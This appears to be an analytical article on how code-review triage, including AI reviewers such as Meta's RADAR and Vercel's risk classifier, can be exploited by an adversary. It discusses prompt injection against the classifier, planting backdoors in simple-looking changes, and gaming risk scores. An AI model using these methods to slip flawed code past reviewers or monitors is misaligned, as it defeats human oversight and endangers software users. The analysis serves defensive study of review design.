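The evidence also differs in each case. The evidence that reviewers give up on large changes comes from the Cisco and Chromium OS results and from developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues who said they often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Most of the evidence that reviewers skim small ones comes from studies of gauges, baggage scans and AI agents. In two of the Mozilla datasets, reviewers missed fewer bugs in patches for problems labelled trivial. That label describes the problem,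 not the length of the patch, but the result suggests that a quick look is often enough when flaws are accidental. None of these researchers ran a direct test, which would put equally serious flaws into two-line and 200-line changes, mix them with ordinary work and count how many flaws reviewers find.

Reviewers are more likely to report giving up on a large change than skimming a small one. A reviewer who abandons a 3,000-line change usually knows it and may say so in a survey, but one who skims a two-line fix may believe they have checked it, like the confident participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. A team that relies on complaints from its reviewers will therefore hear mostly about changes that are too big.

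The usual answer to those complaints is to ask developers for smaller changes. An experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, which Di Biase and colleagues cite, gives this some support. It found that people review small changes much more effectively than long, complex ones. But participants in an experiment know that somebody wants them to read the code. In everyday work, reviewers may read almost none of a small change. Even at Smart Bear's recommended pace of 400 lines an hour, they would spend 18 seconds on a two-line change, which is far too little to work out what Debian's deleted lines did.

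Splitting a large change into smaller ones can also weaken its review under a triage rule. Suppose the team with 1,000 changes a week receives a 1,000-line change and asks the author to divide it into fifty 20-line pieces. Each piece looks simple, so it gets a light check. If a reviewer would have read the original properly, the chance of catching a flaw in it has fallen from 80% to 10%. If the reviewer would have given up and approved it, the team has lost very little, and it may gain something if reviewers read the pieces. Before limiting the size of changes, the team would need to know how its reviewers handle large changes now and decide how many of the new small ones will still get a deep review.

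## Automated systems that decide which code a person reads

Some companies now let software decide which code changes a person reads. At Meta, a system called RADAR approves certain changes and adds them to the company's shared code without anyone reading them. Human reviewers handle the rest. Anthropic sells an AI reviewer that spends more effort on large or complex changes. Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses an AI model to choose which changes can skip human review. People often triage by habit, but these companies had to write down their rules, so we can see how much each rule depends on apparent complexity.

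### How RADAR works

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's reviewers were falling behind. In a year, the number of changes per developer rose 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and a shrinking share of changes got a review within 24 hours. Meta's automated system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), handles changes of low to medium complexity. It first sorts them by author, because the later checks depend on who or what wrote the change.

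| Author | Conditions on the author | Usual risk threshold | Does the AI reviewer read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewriting tool | Meta has approved the tool | None | No |
| AI-based rewriting tool | Meta has approved its settings | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER, an AI coding agent | A clean record and a daily limit | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted tasks | Yes |
| Person | A suitable role and an on-call team | Safest 5% | Yes |

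RACER works from runbooks, which are saved prompts for routine jobs such as deleting unused code. Over the previous 60 days, each runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents (failures in live software serious enough for a formal report), and people must have reverted or rejected few of them. Meta also sets a daily cap, from 10 to 2,000, on the number of changes each runbook can land. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive code.

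RADAR then applies fixed rules that exclude changes to open-source code, changes to code covered by US financial-reporting law, and any change that needs an additional review. For changes written by people, it also checks the test results and looks for banned phrases and file names.

The next step is the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. At a threshold of 20%, only the lowest-scoring fifth of changes can continue. Each part of Meta can set its own threshold, and one set it so loosely for automated authors that it effectively relied on the AI reviewer alone for their changes.

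The AI reviewer checks the code against lists of safe and risky signs. Safe signs include formatting, added tests and the removal of unused code. Risky signs include bugs, security holes and a review-effort score of 4 or above. Any risky sign sends the change to a person. Even without one, the AI reviewer's confidence that the change is safe must be at least 8 out of 10.

Complexity alone can disqualify a change because of the effort score. But Adams and colleagues say the AI reviewer can approve large, trivial clean-ups that simpler rules would stop, so the score is presumably not just a line count. It seems closer to verification effort than to apparent complexity, because the system assigns it after reading the code.

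If a change from an automated author passes, it lands (joins the shared code) after a delay, during which a person can reject it. A human author whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets a stricter set of criteria, nobody has to review it at all.

### What goes into the risk score

Meta developed the score as an alternative to code freezes, which blocked most changes during periods such as the Black Friday weekend. Experts used to list the parts of the code that were too risky to change. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) tested that list on past changes and found that it would have held back 27% of all changes and caught 38% of those that caused incidents. A statistical model that held back the same number would have caught 61%.

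The best predictor in that model was whether any of the files had been involved in an earlier incident. Whether the change touched core services came next, followed by the number of lines changed. The number of files was a weaker predictor, and cyclomatic complexity added almost nothing to the other predictors. So size mattered at Meta, unlike in the study by Kurup and colleagues at Prime Video, but much less than a file's history.

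Meta later moved to a language model that reads the change itself. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested it on about 181,000 changes from one part of the company, 305 of which had caused incidents. Holding back the 5% of changes it scored as riskiest would have caught 26% of the incidents, compared with 19% for the older model. Holding back the riskiest half would have caught 88.5% and missed the 35 incidents caused by changes in the other half.

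Unlike the old model, the new one can recognise that an edit to a dangerous file only adds a comment. But it bases its estimate on the title, the test plan and the code, all of which the author supplies, so an author can write a reassuring title. The old model uses files' incident histories, which an author can't rewrite. Abreu and colleagues describe feeding the new model's estimate into the old one, which would keep those histories in use. They did not test whether a misleading title or test plan lowers the new model's estimate.

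### What the low incident rates show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Meta concludes that it can automate some reviews without making its software less safe.

The comparison can't establish that, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Data from Abreu and colleagues give an idea of how much selection alone can lower the incident rate. About one in 2,600 changes caused an incident in the half that the model rated safer, compared with about one in 335 in the riskier half. The safer half therefore had about an eighth of the incident rate, although Meta's ordinary review process applied to both. A system that approved the safer half without reading any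 of it could start with a similar advantage. RADAR also takes many routine clean-ups from sources with good records, which probably widens the gap.

Meta could learn whether human review would have prevented more problems by sending people a random selection of the changes RADAR was ready to approve and comparing the results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their data did not come from random assignment. Their statistical test shows that the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but changes chosen for low risk should cause fewer incidents than the rest anyway.

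The paper also gives no separate figures for changes that landed without human review. Adams and colleagues calculated the rates for all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. Some of those probably went to human reviewers, and others may never have landed. If none of them landed, the incident rate among changes that did land would be about 1.6 times higher than the reported one, which would still be very low compared with the rate for other changes.

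The paper also says that Meta loosened a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% without making its software less safe. But it cites the same overall revert and incident rates as evidence and gives no figures from before and after the switch, so readers can't tell whether the extra changes caused more incidents.

Experts at Meta also examined every incident caused by RADAR-reviewed changes, and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more useful evidence than the ratios because it bears directly on what human review would have added. However, the judgement was made in hindsight and covers only flaws that became incidents. Adams and colleagues note that engineers may fix a problem without declaring an incident. The data would also omit any backdoor that nobody has triggered, and flaws in unexamined changes cannot be counted.

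The results still give some reassurance about accidental flaws. If RADAR were regularly approving changes that broke Meta's services, the company would probably have noticed after more than 300,000 changes. The results give less reassurance about planted flaws, which need not break anything until their author wants them to.

### An author who wants a low score

Adams and colleagues treat risk as a property of the change and do not discuss whether authors might shape their changes to get a low score. The omission is understandable in a company where most authors are colleagues or routine tools, but it means the paper does not test RADAR against an adversary.

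Some of RADAR's features would make an adversary's job harder anyway. An outsider who took over a new automated tool could not use it straight away, because Meta has to approve the tool first and RACER runbooks must build up a record. The daily caps limit the damage if a trusted runbook goes wrong. A person writing a change must normally get it into the safest 5%, and the AI reviewer looks specifically for security problems such as ways around authentication. The same change has to pass all of these checks, and someone can still reject it during the delay.

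These protections work better against a flood of bad changes than against a single one. A cap of 10 changes a day still allows a backdoor. A source can have a clean record because its changes are good, or because nobody has found their flaws. If the same AI model writes changes for many runbooks, separate records for each runbook may be weak evidence of whether the model can be trusted.

RADAR's list of safe signs is another possible weakness. The two lines disabled in the Debian case could easily have passed for unused code. Unless the AI reviewer worked out what the lines did, the edit would match one of those signs.

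Meta has thought about how honest authors respond to the score. Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers caused more incidents, probably because engineers ask for extra help with work that worries them. An author could lower a score based on this pattern by removing a reviewer. The researchers say Meta cannot deploy a model that seems to tell developers to do less reviewing or testing, so they looked for other predictors. Once people know what lowers a score, some of them will do it, though an adversary's reasons would differ from an honest author's.

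### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

Meta also uses the risk score to give some changes more human attention. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 15,794 changes that the model had placed in the riskiest 5% (*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*). For about half of them, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to land the change without the right approval. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason. The other half went through the usual process.

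Over five weeks, authors in the group with the extra reviewer abandoned 13% more changes. Reviewers left 6% more comments, and 10% more changes ended with a score below the high-risk threshold. Changes took only 0.45% longer to process. Because Meta assigned the changes at random, the new procedure probably caused these differences. RADAR's incident rates don't support a similar conclusion about cause.

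We do not know whether it prevented incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues measured activity and risk scores, and acknowledge that neither directly measures safety. The trial was also too small to detect a modest improvement. If its changes caused incidents at the rate Abreu and colleagues found among the riskiest 5%, each group would have had about 70 incidents. A 10% reduction would be only seven incidents, which chance could easily produce.

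The lower scores are especially hard to interpret. Authors could see that the model had flagged their change and which lines it had marked as risky. Many reworked the change until its score fell below the threshold and it no longer needed the extra approval. Some of the rework must have made the code safer, but some may only have lowered the score. This feedback helps honest authors, but an adversary could also use it to practise getting changes below the threshold.

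In the group with the extra reviewer, reviewers spent only about 1% more time actively looking at changes. In a second trial, every change got an extra reviewer, but for half of them a newer method chose that reviewer, giving more weight to recent work with the author and the code. Reviewing time rose by about 11% in that half. The second trial covered a narrower group of changes and ran for only two weeks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a team planning deeper reviews should consider who reviews a change as well as how many reviewers it has.

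### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's Code Review reads code to help human reviewers, but a person still has to approve each change. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported its release on 9 March. The launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, describes several AI agents that look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. Large or complex changes get more agents and a closer read than trivial ones.

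Within Anthropic, the tool reported findings in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues per change, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Some of this gap may exist because the tool used more agents on large changes, which weakens the case for concentrating review on them. Anthropic has not published results for small changes reviewed as intensively.

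The comparison also reverses if we count findings per line. An average of 0.5 issues in fewer than 50 lines is more than 10 per thousand lines, while 7.5 issues in more than 1,000 lines is fewer than 7.5 per thousand. This is a rough calculation, and very small changes tend to produce high rates, as in the Cisco study. But if an hour of review covers a fixed number of lines, these figures are no reason to review the large changes first.

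Anthropic says its engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as wrong. VentureBeat's *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code* points out that busy developers may ignore a wrong finding rather than mark it, and that Anthropic had not published a controlled comparison with expert reviewers. Measuring how many flaws the tool missed would also require such a comparison.

In one case, an engineer at Anthropic submitted a one-line change to a live service. It looked routine, and Anthropic says changes like it normally get quick approval. Code Review marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication, which checks who is using the service. The engineer fixed the change before it was merged and said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

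The case supports checking small changes, but it is less clear whether it supports checking them lightly, because Anthropic does not report how many agents read the line. If the line got the light pass, a light pass by an AI system can find a serious flaw that a person would probably have missed. If it got a deeper read, the system must have judged it complex for some reason other than its length. Either way, the number of lines would have been as misleading as it was for the Apple and Debian edits.

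One success is also not enough to estimate how often the light pass fails, and Anthropic chose this case for a product announcement, where it had reason to show a success. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, the agents also examine the code around the edited lines. Examining that code may be most of the work in reviewing a one-line change to an authentication system.

Cost is the main argument for scaling. Anthropic says a review averages $15 to $25. At that price, the team with 1,000 changes a week would pay $15,000 to $25,000 a week for the tool to review them all. A lighter pass for most of the 900 simple-looking changes could save much of that and would still be better than approving them unread.

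Anthropic's later guidance for software teams instead emphasises giving every change the same set of review passes, one each for bugs, security and compliance with the team's plans. This need not contradict the launch post. According to the documentation, each agent looks for a different kind of problem, and the cost still rises with size and complexity. So the tool may look for the same kinds of problem in every change but spend longer on some changes than on others.

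Identical passes give every change at least some scrutiny, however simple it looks. This resembles a minimum sampling rate, except that everything gets a light reading instead of a chance of a deep review. The guidance also lets teams exclude automatically generated files, which saves time but means that edits made to those files by hand could go unreviewed.

Other parts of the guidance would help against an adversary. It calls for approval from a named human owner, because GitHub can count a bot's approval as a person's. It also calls for cancelling an approval when the author adds new code, because otherwise an author could get a harmless change approved and then add the flaw.

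### Vercel's classifier

Vercel decides whether a person must review a change mainly by what the code does. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an AI model that labels each change in its largest code repository as high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity are high risk and need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, documentation or tests are low risk and don't need one. Neither does refactoring, which reorganises code without meaning to change what it does.

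The system uses size in only one fixed rule, which treats any change to 100 or more files as high risk. People must also review changes to certain protected files, regardless of the model's label. Labelling a change costs about five cents, so the team with 1,000 changes a week would pay roughly $54. Labelling is much cheaper than Anthropic's reviews because the model only has to classify the change, not search it thoroughly for bugs.

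This approach would probably have helped with the Apple and Debian flaws, because both edits changed security code. However, the model failed to label 8% of security changes as high risk, and it defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the code.

Vercel reports that nobody reverted any of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, which is consistent with a true revert rate of up to about 0.6%. Engineers reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review. But Vercel did not choose at random which changes skipped review. Authors could still request a review, and they may have done so more often when they were unsure about their work. Like Meta's figures, the revert rates cover only problems that somebody noticed.

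Human review was not a strong safeguard before the switch. Over half of approvals had no comments, and 18% took less than five minutes. After the switch, reviewers raised security concerns in 27% of high-risk changes, up from 6%. This is what a triage rule is supposed to achieve, although Vercel compared two periods and other things may have changed between them. The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had correctly labelled high risk and that a person had then reviewed and approved.

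Unlike Adams and colleagues, Vercel explicitly considers an adversary. Its engineers worried that an author might hide instructions to the model in a change, so they remove invisible characters and test the system against three attacks of this kind. First-time contributors never get automatic approval. If the model fails or gives an invalid answer, a person must review the change.

Vercel says the worst result of a successful attack is "one low-risk PR getting auto-approved". This understates the danger, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled as low risk. The rule about protected files limits the damage only for the files on the list.

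An adversary may also be able to get bad code approved without hiding instructions to the model in it. A trusted author, or someone using a trusted author's account, could submit a real refactoring that contains one deliberate mistake. The model might accurately describe the change as refactoring and approve it without a human reviewer. Vercel's three tests would not detect this because the change contains no instructions to the model, only a flaw in a type of code that people no longer check.

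## The argument that triage by complexity can be exploited

Vercel's classifier has a weakness that any triage rule can share: once people know which kind of work gets little scrutiny, someone can hide a flaw in it. For rules based on apparent complexity, the argument has five premises:

1. Deep review is scarce, so most items get only a light check.
2. Overseers give their deep reviews to the items that look complex.
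3. An adversary can make a harmful item look simple.
4. The adversary knows the triage rule or can learn it.
5. The light check would probably miss the flaw.

If all five are true, the adversary does best by putting the flaw in a simple-looking item, and planted flaws will be concentrated among the items that overseers check least. This conclusion does not cover how common planted flaws are.

### Accidents and intent in the same example

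The team with 1,000 changes a week has good reason to favour complex changes if it worries only about accidents. Suppose 20% of the 100 complex changes and 1% of the 900 simple ones contain an accidental flaw, for a total of 20 flaws in complex changes and 9 in simple ones. The team could give all 100 deep reviews to the complex changes or to 100 changes chosen at random.

| Who gets the 100 deep reviews | Accidental flaws caught, out of 29 | Chance of catching a planted flaw in a complex change | Chance of catching a planted flaw in a simple change |
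|---|---|---|---|
| Complex changes only | 16.9 | 80% | 10% |
| Changes chosen at random | 4.9 | 17% | 17% |

With the complexity rule, deep reviews catch 16 of the 20 flaws in complex changes, and light checks catch an average of 0.9 of the other 9 flaws. With random selection, every change has a 10% chance of a deep review, so the team has a 17% chance of catching any given flaw (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%).

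The complexity rule therefore catches more than three times as many accidental flaws. But an adversary who can choose either form will choose the simple one, which the rule catches only 10% of the time.

Random selection improves on that by just seven percentage points, and it causes the team to miss 12 more accidental flaws a week. If planted and accidental flaws did equal harm, random selection would be the better choice only if the team faced more than about 171 planted flaws a week. If the team faced only one a week, that flaw would have to do about 171 times as much harm as an accidental one. A backdoor in widely used encryption software could easily do that much harm, but one in an internal dashboard probably would not. The team could also divide its deep reviews between the two methods, and the best split would depend on how many planted flaws it faces and how harmful they are relative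 to accidental ones.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009, *Nature plays with dice*) found a similar contrast in a model of how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. The best policy against chance events concentrates the money where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site. The model assumes that the effect of protection is proportional to spending, which is rarely quite true, but the contrast does not seem to depend on fine details.

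### Whether deep review is scarce and follows complexity

AI reviewers may make deep review less scarce. Before Anthropic introduced its Code Review tool internally, 16% of its code changes received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did. If such tools become cheap enough to examine every change closely, the argument's premise that deep review is scarce will no longer hold. That has not happened yet at Anthropic, where software now does some of the rationing that engineers used to do.

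The depth of review may also depend on something other than complexity. If tired reviewers approve huge changes almost unread, the blind spot is in those changes rather than in small ones. Meta and Vercel rely more on a file's history or on what the code does than on the size of the change, so an adversary there would have to make a change look safe, which may be harder than making it short.

### Whether serious harm can look simple

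Some harmful behaviour takes a lot of code. A program that searches a company's files, picks out the valuable ones and sends them to an outside server would be hard to pass off as a two-line fix. Weakening an existing protection usually takes much less code. Przymus and colleagues found that the edits that fix vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel are typically narrower and simpler than the edits that introduce them, and undoing a short fix could bring the vulnerability back. Many of these vulnerabilities may be minor, however, because the kernel team catalogues anything that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result".

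An adversary may accept a less damaging flaw if it is more likely to pass. Let G be what the adversary gains if the flaw gets through, and q the chance that the overseer catches it. Ignoring any punishment, the adversary prefers the simple form when:

(1 − q_simple) × G_simple > (1 − q_complex) × G_complex

In the example, this condition is 0.9 × G_simple > 0.2 × G_complex. Disguising the flaw in a simple form is therefore worthwhile if that form achieves more than about 22% of what the complex form would. Punishment makes the simple form even more attractive, because the overseer catches the complex form more often.

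The need for disguise still helps the overseer by pushing adversaries towards weaker attacks. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) studies this trade-off in a model where attackers choose what type of person to recruit and defenders choose which types to search. Defenders more often search the types that are more likely to complete an attack once past the checkpoint, so attackers tend to send less reliable ones. The paper's laboratory results broadly fit that pattern. Triage can reduce harm in this way without catching anyone, but a team that looks only at the flaws it caught would miss this benefit.

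An adversary might also split a large harmful change into small pieces, but then every piece has to pass. If a light check of each piece has an independent 10% chance of exposing the scheme, a change split into three pieces gets through 73% of the time, and one split into ten gets through 35% of the time. A single complex change gets through only 20% of the time, so splitting works better for up to 15 pieces. With random selection, a single change of either form gets through 83% of the time, and splitting only adds risk.

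The 10% figure could be wrong in either direction. A fragment may look harmless because it is harmless on its own, which would make the scheme harder to detect. But each piece leaves a record of its author, date and stated purpose. An investigator who finds one suspicious piece can go back through the others, so splitting may be much riskier for an adversary who needs to stay hidden for years than for one who needs only a week.

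### What a simple change has permission to do

A short edit can do serious damage only if it affects something important, so a team can require a deep review for every change to its login, payment and encryption code, whatever the size. An adversary can easily shorten an edit but usually can't move the encryption code into an unprotected file. G_simple may then fall below the 22% threshold for the changes that are still lightly checked, and an adversary would no longer gain by disguising a flaw as a simple change.

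This is probably the best objection to the argument, but the protection uses part of the review budget. Suppose that 60 of the 900 simple-looking changes touch protected code. If the team moves 60 deep reviews to them from complex changes elsewhere, and protected code has the same accident rate as other code, it will catch about eight fewer accidental flaws a week. That may be worthwhile, since flaws in protected code tend to do more harm. If several hundred simple-looking changes touched protected code each week, the team would have to ration deep reviews there too.

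The team also has to know which code is important. Programs share libraries and settings, so an edit to an unprotected file can change how protected code behaves. Permissions work best where the software enforces the separation, for example by preventing a reporting tool from writing to the payment database. A list of sensitive files is weaker because it depends on someone noticing every connection.

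### Whether the adversary can learn the rule

Some overseers publish their rules, as Anthropic does in the documentation for its paying customers. Colleagues can learn each other's reviewing habits by submitting good changes. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) assumes that the adversary knows the audit strategy, either from watching or because the auditor published it. This follows the computer security principle that a protection should work even when everyone knows how it works.

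People can also learn a secret rule from its results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites a German project that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. An adversary needs to know much less, only that short changes usually get less attention.

For the same reason, a noisy rule helps the overseer only moderately. Suppose the team misjudges complexity so often that 45 of its 100 deep reviews go to simple-looking changes and 55 to complex ones. The adversary still prefers the simple form, because a planted flaw has a 13.5% chance of discovery in a simple change and a 48.5% chance in a complex one.

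Some theoretical evidence suggests that secrecy can backfire. Ghalme and colleagues compared a lender that publishes a rule designed to withstand gaming with one that keeps the same rule secret. Under some conditions, the secret rule produced more errors, because applicants who slightly misunderstood it adjusted their applications in ways the lender hadn't planned for. But the applicants whose outcomes changed were those the lender would have approved under the public rule but refused under the secret one. This is a drawback of secrecy, but it does not show that a secret triage rule lets more planted flaws through.

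Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker who keeps revising a rule while people respond to an average of past versions. The worst-case number of mistakes sometimes grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight people give to older versions. This factor is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. These results don't transfer directly to code review, because the model assumes that the decision-maker learns the truth about every case soon after deciding it, whereas an overseer who passes a well-hidden backdoor may never discover it.

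Secrecy may still deter some people. Lang and Wambach (2013) showed in *The fog of fraud* that insurers can discourage false claims by leaving claimants unsure how likely detection is, provided the claimants dislike unknown odds. This probably works better on someone who makes one claim in ten years than on a programmer who submits changes every day and can see what happens to them.

An adversary can also research the available attacks without seeing the overseer's rule. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine two attacks with a 60% and a 30% chance of success. A defender who knows only these odds would defend entirely against the first. But if the attacker can find out whether the first attack would work, there is a 40% chance they will switch to the second. Dividing the defence between the two would then save an expected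 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending against only the first. Keeping the defender's assessment secret would make no difference, because the attacker's advantage comes from their own research.

### The airport-screening dispute

Security researchers have long debated whether attackers can defeat a triage rule by testing it. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) concluded in *Carnival Booth* that airport screening based on passenger profiles can be less secure than random searches if attackers can probe it.

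Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that probing may also discourage an attack. In their example, the profile has a 60% chance of flagging a lone attacker for extra screening. Ordinary screening finds the weapon 20% of the time and extra screening 85% of the time. The attacker will go ahead only if the chance of success is at least 25%.

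Without a trial run, the attacker's overall chance of success is 41% (0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%), which is high enough to go ahead. After a trial run, an attacker whom the profile flags has only a 15% chance and gives up, while one whom it does not flag has an 80% chance and goes ahead. The overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32% (0.4 × 80%), so the trial run has made the airport safer.

This result holds only if a flagged attacker has no alternative. If two people were willing to carry out the attack, and the profile classified them independently, there would be a 64% chance that at least one avoided the flag. With the other numbers unchanged, the attack would succeed 51% of the time. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that the classifications would be independent, because intelligence services may recognise links between members of a group. They also say that probing can sometimes discourage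 groups too.

The reply is less reassuring for code review. A passenger may be unable to alter what the profile measures, but an author whose code change gets a deep review can make the next one look simpler. Deterrence is also weaker when a simple-looking flaw has a 90% chance of passing, especially if a reviewer who finds it would assume it was a mistake.

*Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011) examines when profiling still helps. It models a scheme that gives lighter screening to travellers who pass a background check and uses the saved effort to screen everyone else more closely. Without the scheme, 20 out of 100 attackers get through. If half of the public applies and no attackers do, the number falls to 8.9. If half of the attackers also apply, it is 16.7, and if they all apply, it is 19.6. So the scheme can help even when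 some attackers apply, but the benefit almost disappears when they all do.

These figures assume that the background check rejects 70% of attackers and that officials choose the best screening level for each case, which in practice they could do only if they knew how many attackers had applied. A rule based on apparent complexity has no such check, because the author decides how the change looks. If every attacker could enter the lightly screened line, any cut in its screening would let more of them through. A code-review team could use the author's past record as a kind of background check, as Meta does for its automated tools, though this would not stop an author who behaved well until the attack.

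The effect of profiling also depends on the design of the whole system. *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan, 2010) examined an arrangement in which officers search everyone the profile flags and send the rest through a screening machine. It found that profiling could make security worse if the machine was very good. *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* (Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues, 2013) found that the best profiling arrangement did at least as well as no profiling, even when attackers could game the profile, and that the benefits were larger when gaming was harder. This result is fairly modest, because a designer who is free to choose the arrangement can give an unreliable profile very little influence.

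*Profiling, Screening and Criminal Recruitment* (Cotton and Li, 2013) models a criminal organisation that chooses recruits by their visible characteristics, much as an author can choose how a change looks. In the model, the most effective policy restricted profiling only moderately, and requiring officers to treat every group equally never improved enforcement.

These models give overseers a reason to limit how much they rely on any feature that an adversary can choose, but little reason to abandon triage altogether.

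### Whether the light check would miss the flaw

Martonosi and Barnett also give a formula for the chance of stopping an attack when there are few random searches. In terms of code review, it is roughly:

chance of catching the flaw = L + C × (D − L)

L is the chance that a light check catches the flaw, D is the chance that a deep review catches it, and C is the chance that the triage rule selects the change for deep review. If an adversary can make any flaw look simple, C falls to zero and the chance of catching a planted flaw is just L, however good the team's deep reviews are.

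Improving the light check can therefore be more useful than redirecting deep reviews. If the team raised L from 10% to 17%, it would catch as many planted flaws in simple changes as random selection does, while still giving its deep reviews to complex changes. But it would have to improve 900 checks a week, perhaps with better automated tests or a cheap AI reviewer.

Light checks may already work better on simple changes, because there is less to read. If they caught half of the flaws in them, the adversary would still prefer the simple form, which would get through 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the complex form. Assuming both forms were equally valuable, the adversary would stop preferring the simple one only if light checks caught at least 80% of its flaws. The one-line authentication error that Anthropic's tool caught suggests that quick automated checks might reach that rate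 for some kinds of flaw. The Debian flaw was just as short, but a quick look would very probably have missed it.

Even a light check limits what an adversary can try. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers could bring larger weapons through a line with no screening, and assume that trusted travellers still get at least a quarter of normal screening. Automated tests similarly limit attacks on software, because a planted flaw must leave every tested feature working.

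Deep reviews can also fail. The passenger profile in use on 11 September 2001 flagged six of the 19 hijackers, but extra screening at the time did not look for box cutters, and all of the hijackers boarded. If a deep review is no better than a light check at finding a particular flaw, the adversary gains nothing by making the flawed work look simple, and triage does not help the overseer catch the flaw.

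### When the argument holds

The argument is strongest where trusted authors submit many small changes, a short edit can reach critical code, and the light check is little more than a skim. An adversary on such a team loses very little by choosing an attack that looks simple. Keeping the triage rule secret doesn't help much, since a few weeks of ordinary work would reveal the general pattern.

Better light checks, tighter permissions and occasional deep reviews of simple changes all weaken the argument, even when they are not enough to defeat it. The adversary may still prefer a simple-looking change, but will have to settle for a less harmful flaw or a lower chance of success. In the example, the adversary stops preferring the simple form if that form achieves less than 22% of what the complex form would, or if light checks become as good as deep reviews at finding flaws in simple changes.

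The argument also fails if reviewers approve the largest changes unread, or if the triage rule sorts changes by author instead of complexity. An adversary would then use a very large change or a trusted colleague's account.

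## Evidence that people move towards lightly checked forms

The argument that adversaries can exploit triage assumes that people notice which work gets little scrutiny and move towards it. Researchers have observed this in laboratory audits and in government purchasing, and a fraud specialist has described it in health insurance. None of these cases involved planting flaws in code, and the overseers rarely based their scrutiny on apparent complexity itself, responding instead to the risk of error, the number of steps, the price, or mistakes in the paperwork. The evidence therefore applies to code review only by analogy, though some of the analogies are close.

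### Bowlin's audit game

The most direct test is a laboratory game about company accounts. Auditors commonly use risk-based auditing, spending more time on the accounts most likely to be wrong. An estimate of future warranty costs leaves more room for honest mistakes than a bank balance. Accounting researchers call the risk of such mistakes non-strategic, because it doesn't depend on what anyone expects the auditor to do. Strategic risk arises when managers predict where the auditor will look and misstate something else.

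In *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk*, Bowlin (2011) had some participants play auditors and others managers. The auditors divided their resources among accounts with different levels of non-strategic risk, and the managers could deliberately misstate an account. Bowlin asked some of the auditors to predict what the managers expected of the audit and how they would respond to it. The auditors' resources also varied.

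Left to themselves, the auditors concentrated on the high-risk accounts, and the managers overrode the low-risk accounts more often. An auditor who considers only honest errors can therefore badly underestimate the chance that a low-risk account is misstated. If such an account has a 2% chance of containing an honest error and managers override it one time in ten, the chance that it is misstated is about 12%, six times the auditor's estimate.

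Auditors who had to predict the managers' behaviour gave more resources to the low-risk accounts, but they don't seem to have taken those resources from the high-risk ones. In the dissertation version, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, the prompted auditors used more resources in total, and almost all of the increase went to low-risk accounts, so the other auditors must have left some resources unused. A software team that already uses all 100 of its deep reviews every week has none to spare, and the game doesn't show what the team would be willing to give up.

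Bowlin's result supports the strategic part of the argument well, since people in the manager's role did work out which accounts were lightly checked and exploit that. It is weaker evidence about disguise, because the managers chose among accounts that already differed in risk, whereas an author who wants to exploit triage by complexity has to make a harmful change look simple. The game also doesn't measure how common fraud is, because it gave every manager the opportunity to misstate accounts and a reason to think about it.

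### Why auditors overlook strategic risk

A risk ranking may distract auditors from thinking about intent. *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud* reports an experiment in which auditors used differences in the accounts' risk of honest error as a shortcut and gave little attention to managers' incentives. When the accounts did not differ in that risk, auditors responded more to incentives such as the penalty for misreporting.

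The auditors still did not respond as game theory predicts. They audited more when the penalty was large, although a large penalty should itself deter managers and reduce the need for audits. If code reviewers think the same way, showing them a complexity score could make them less likely to consider what a dishonest author would do, but none of this research tested that.

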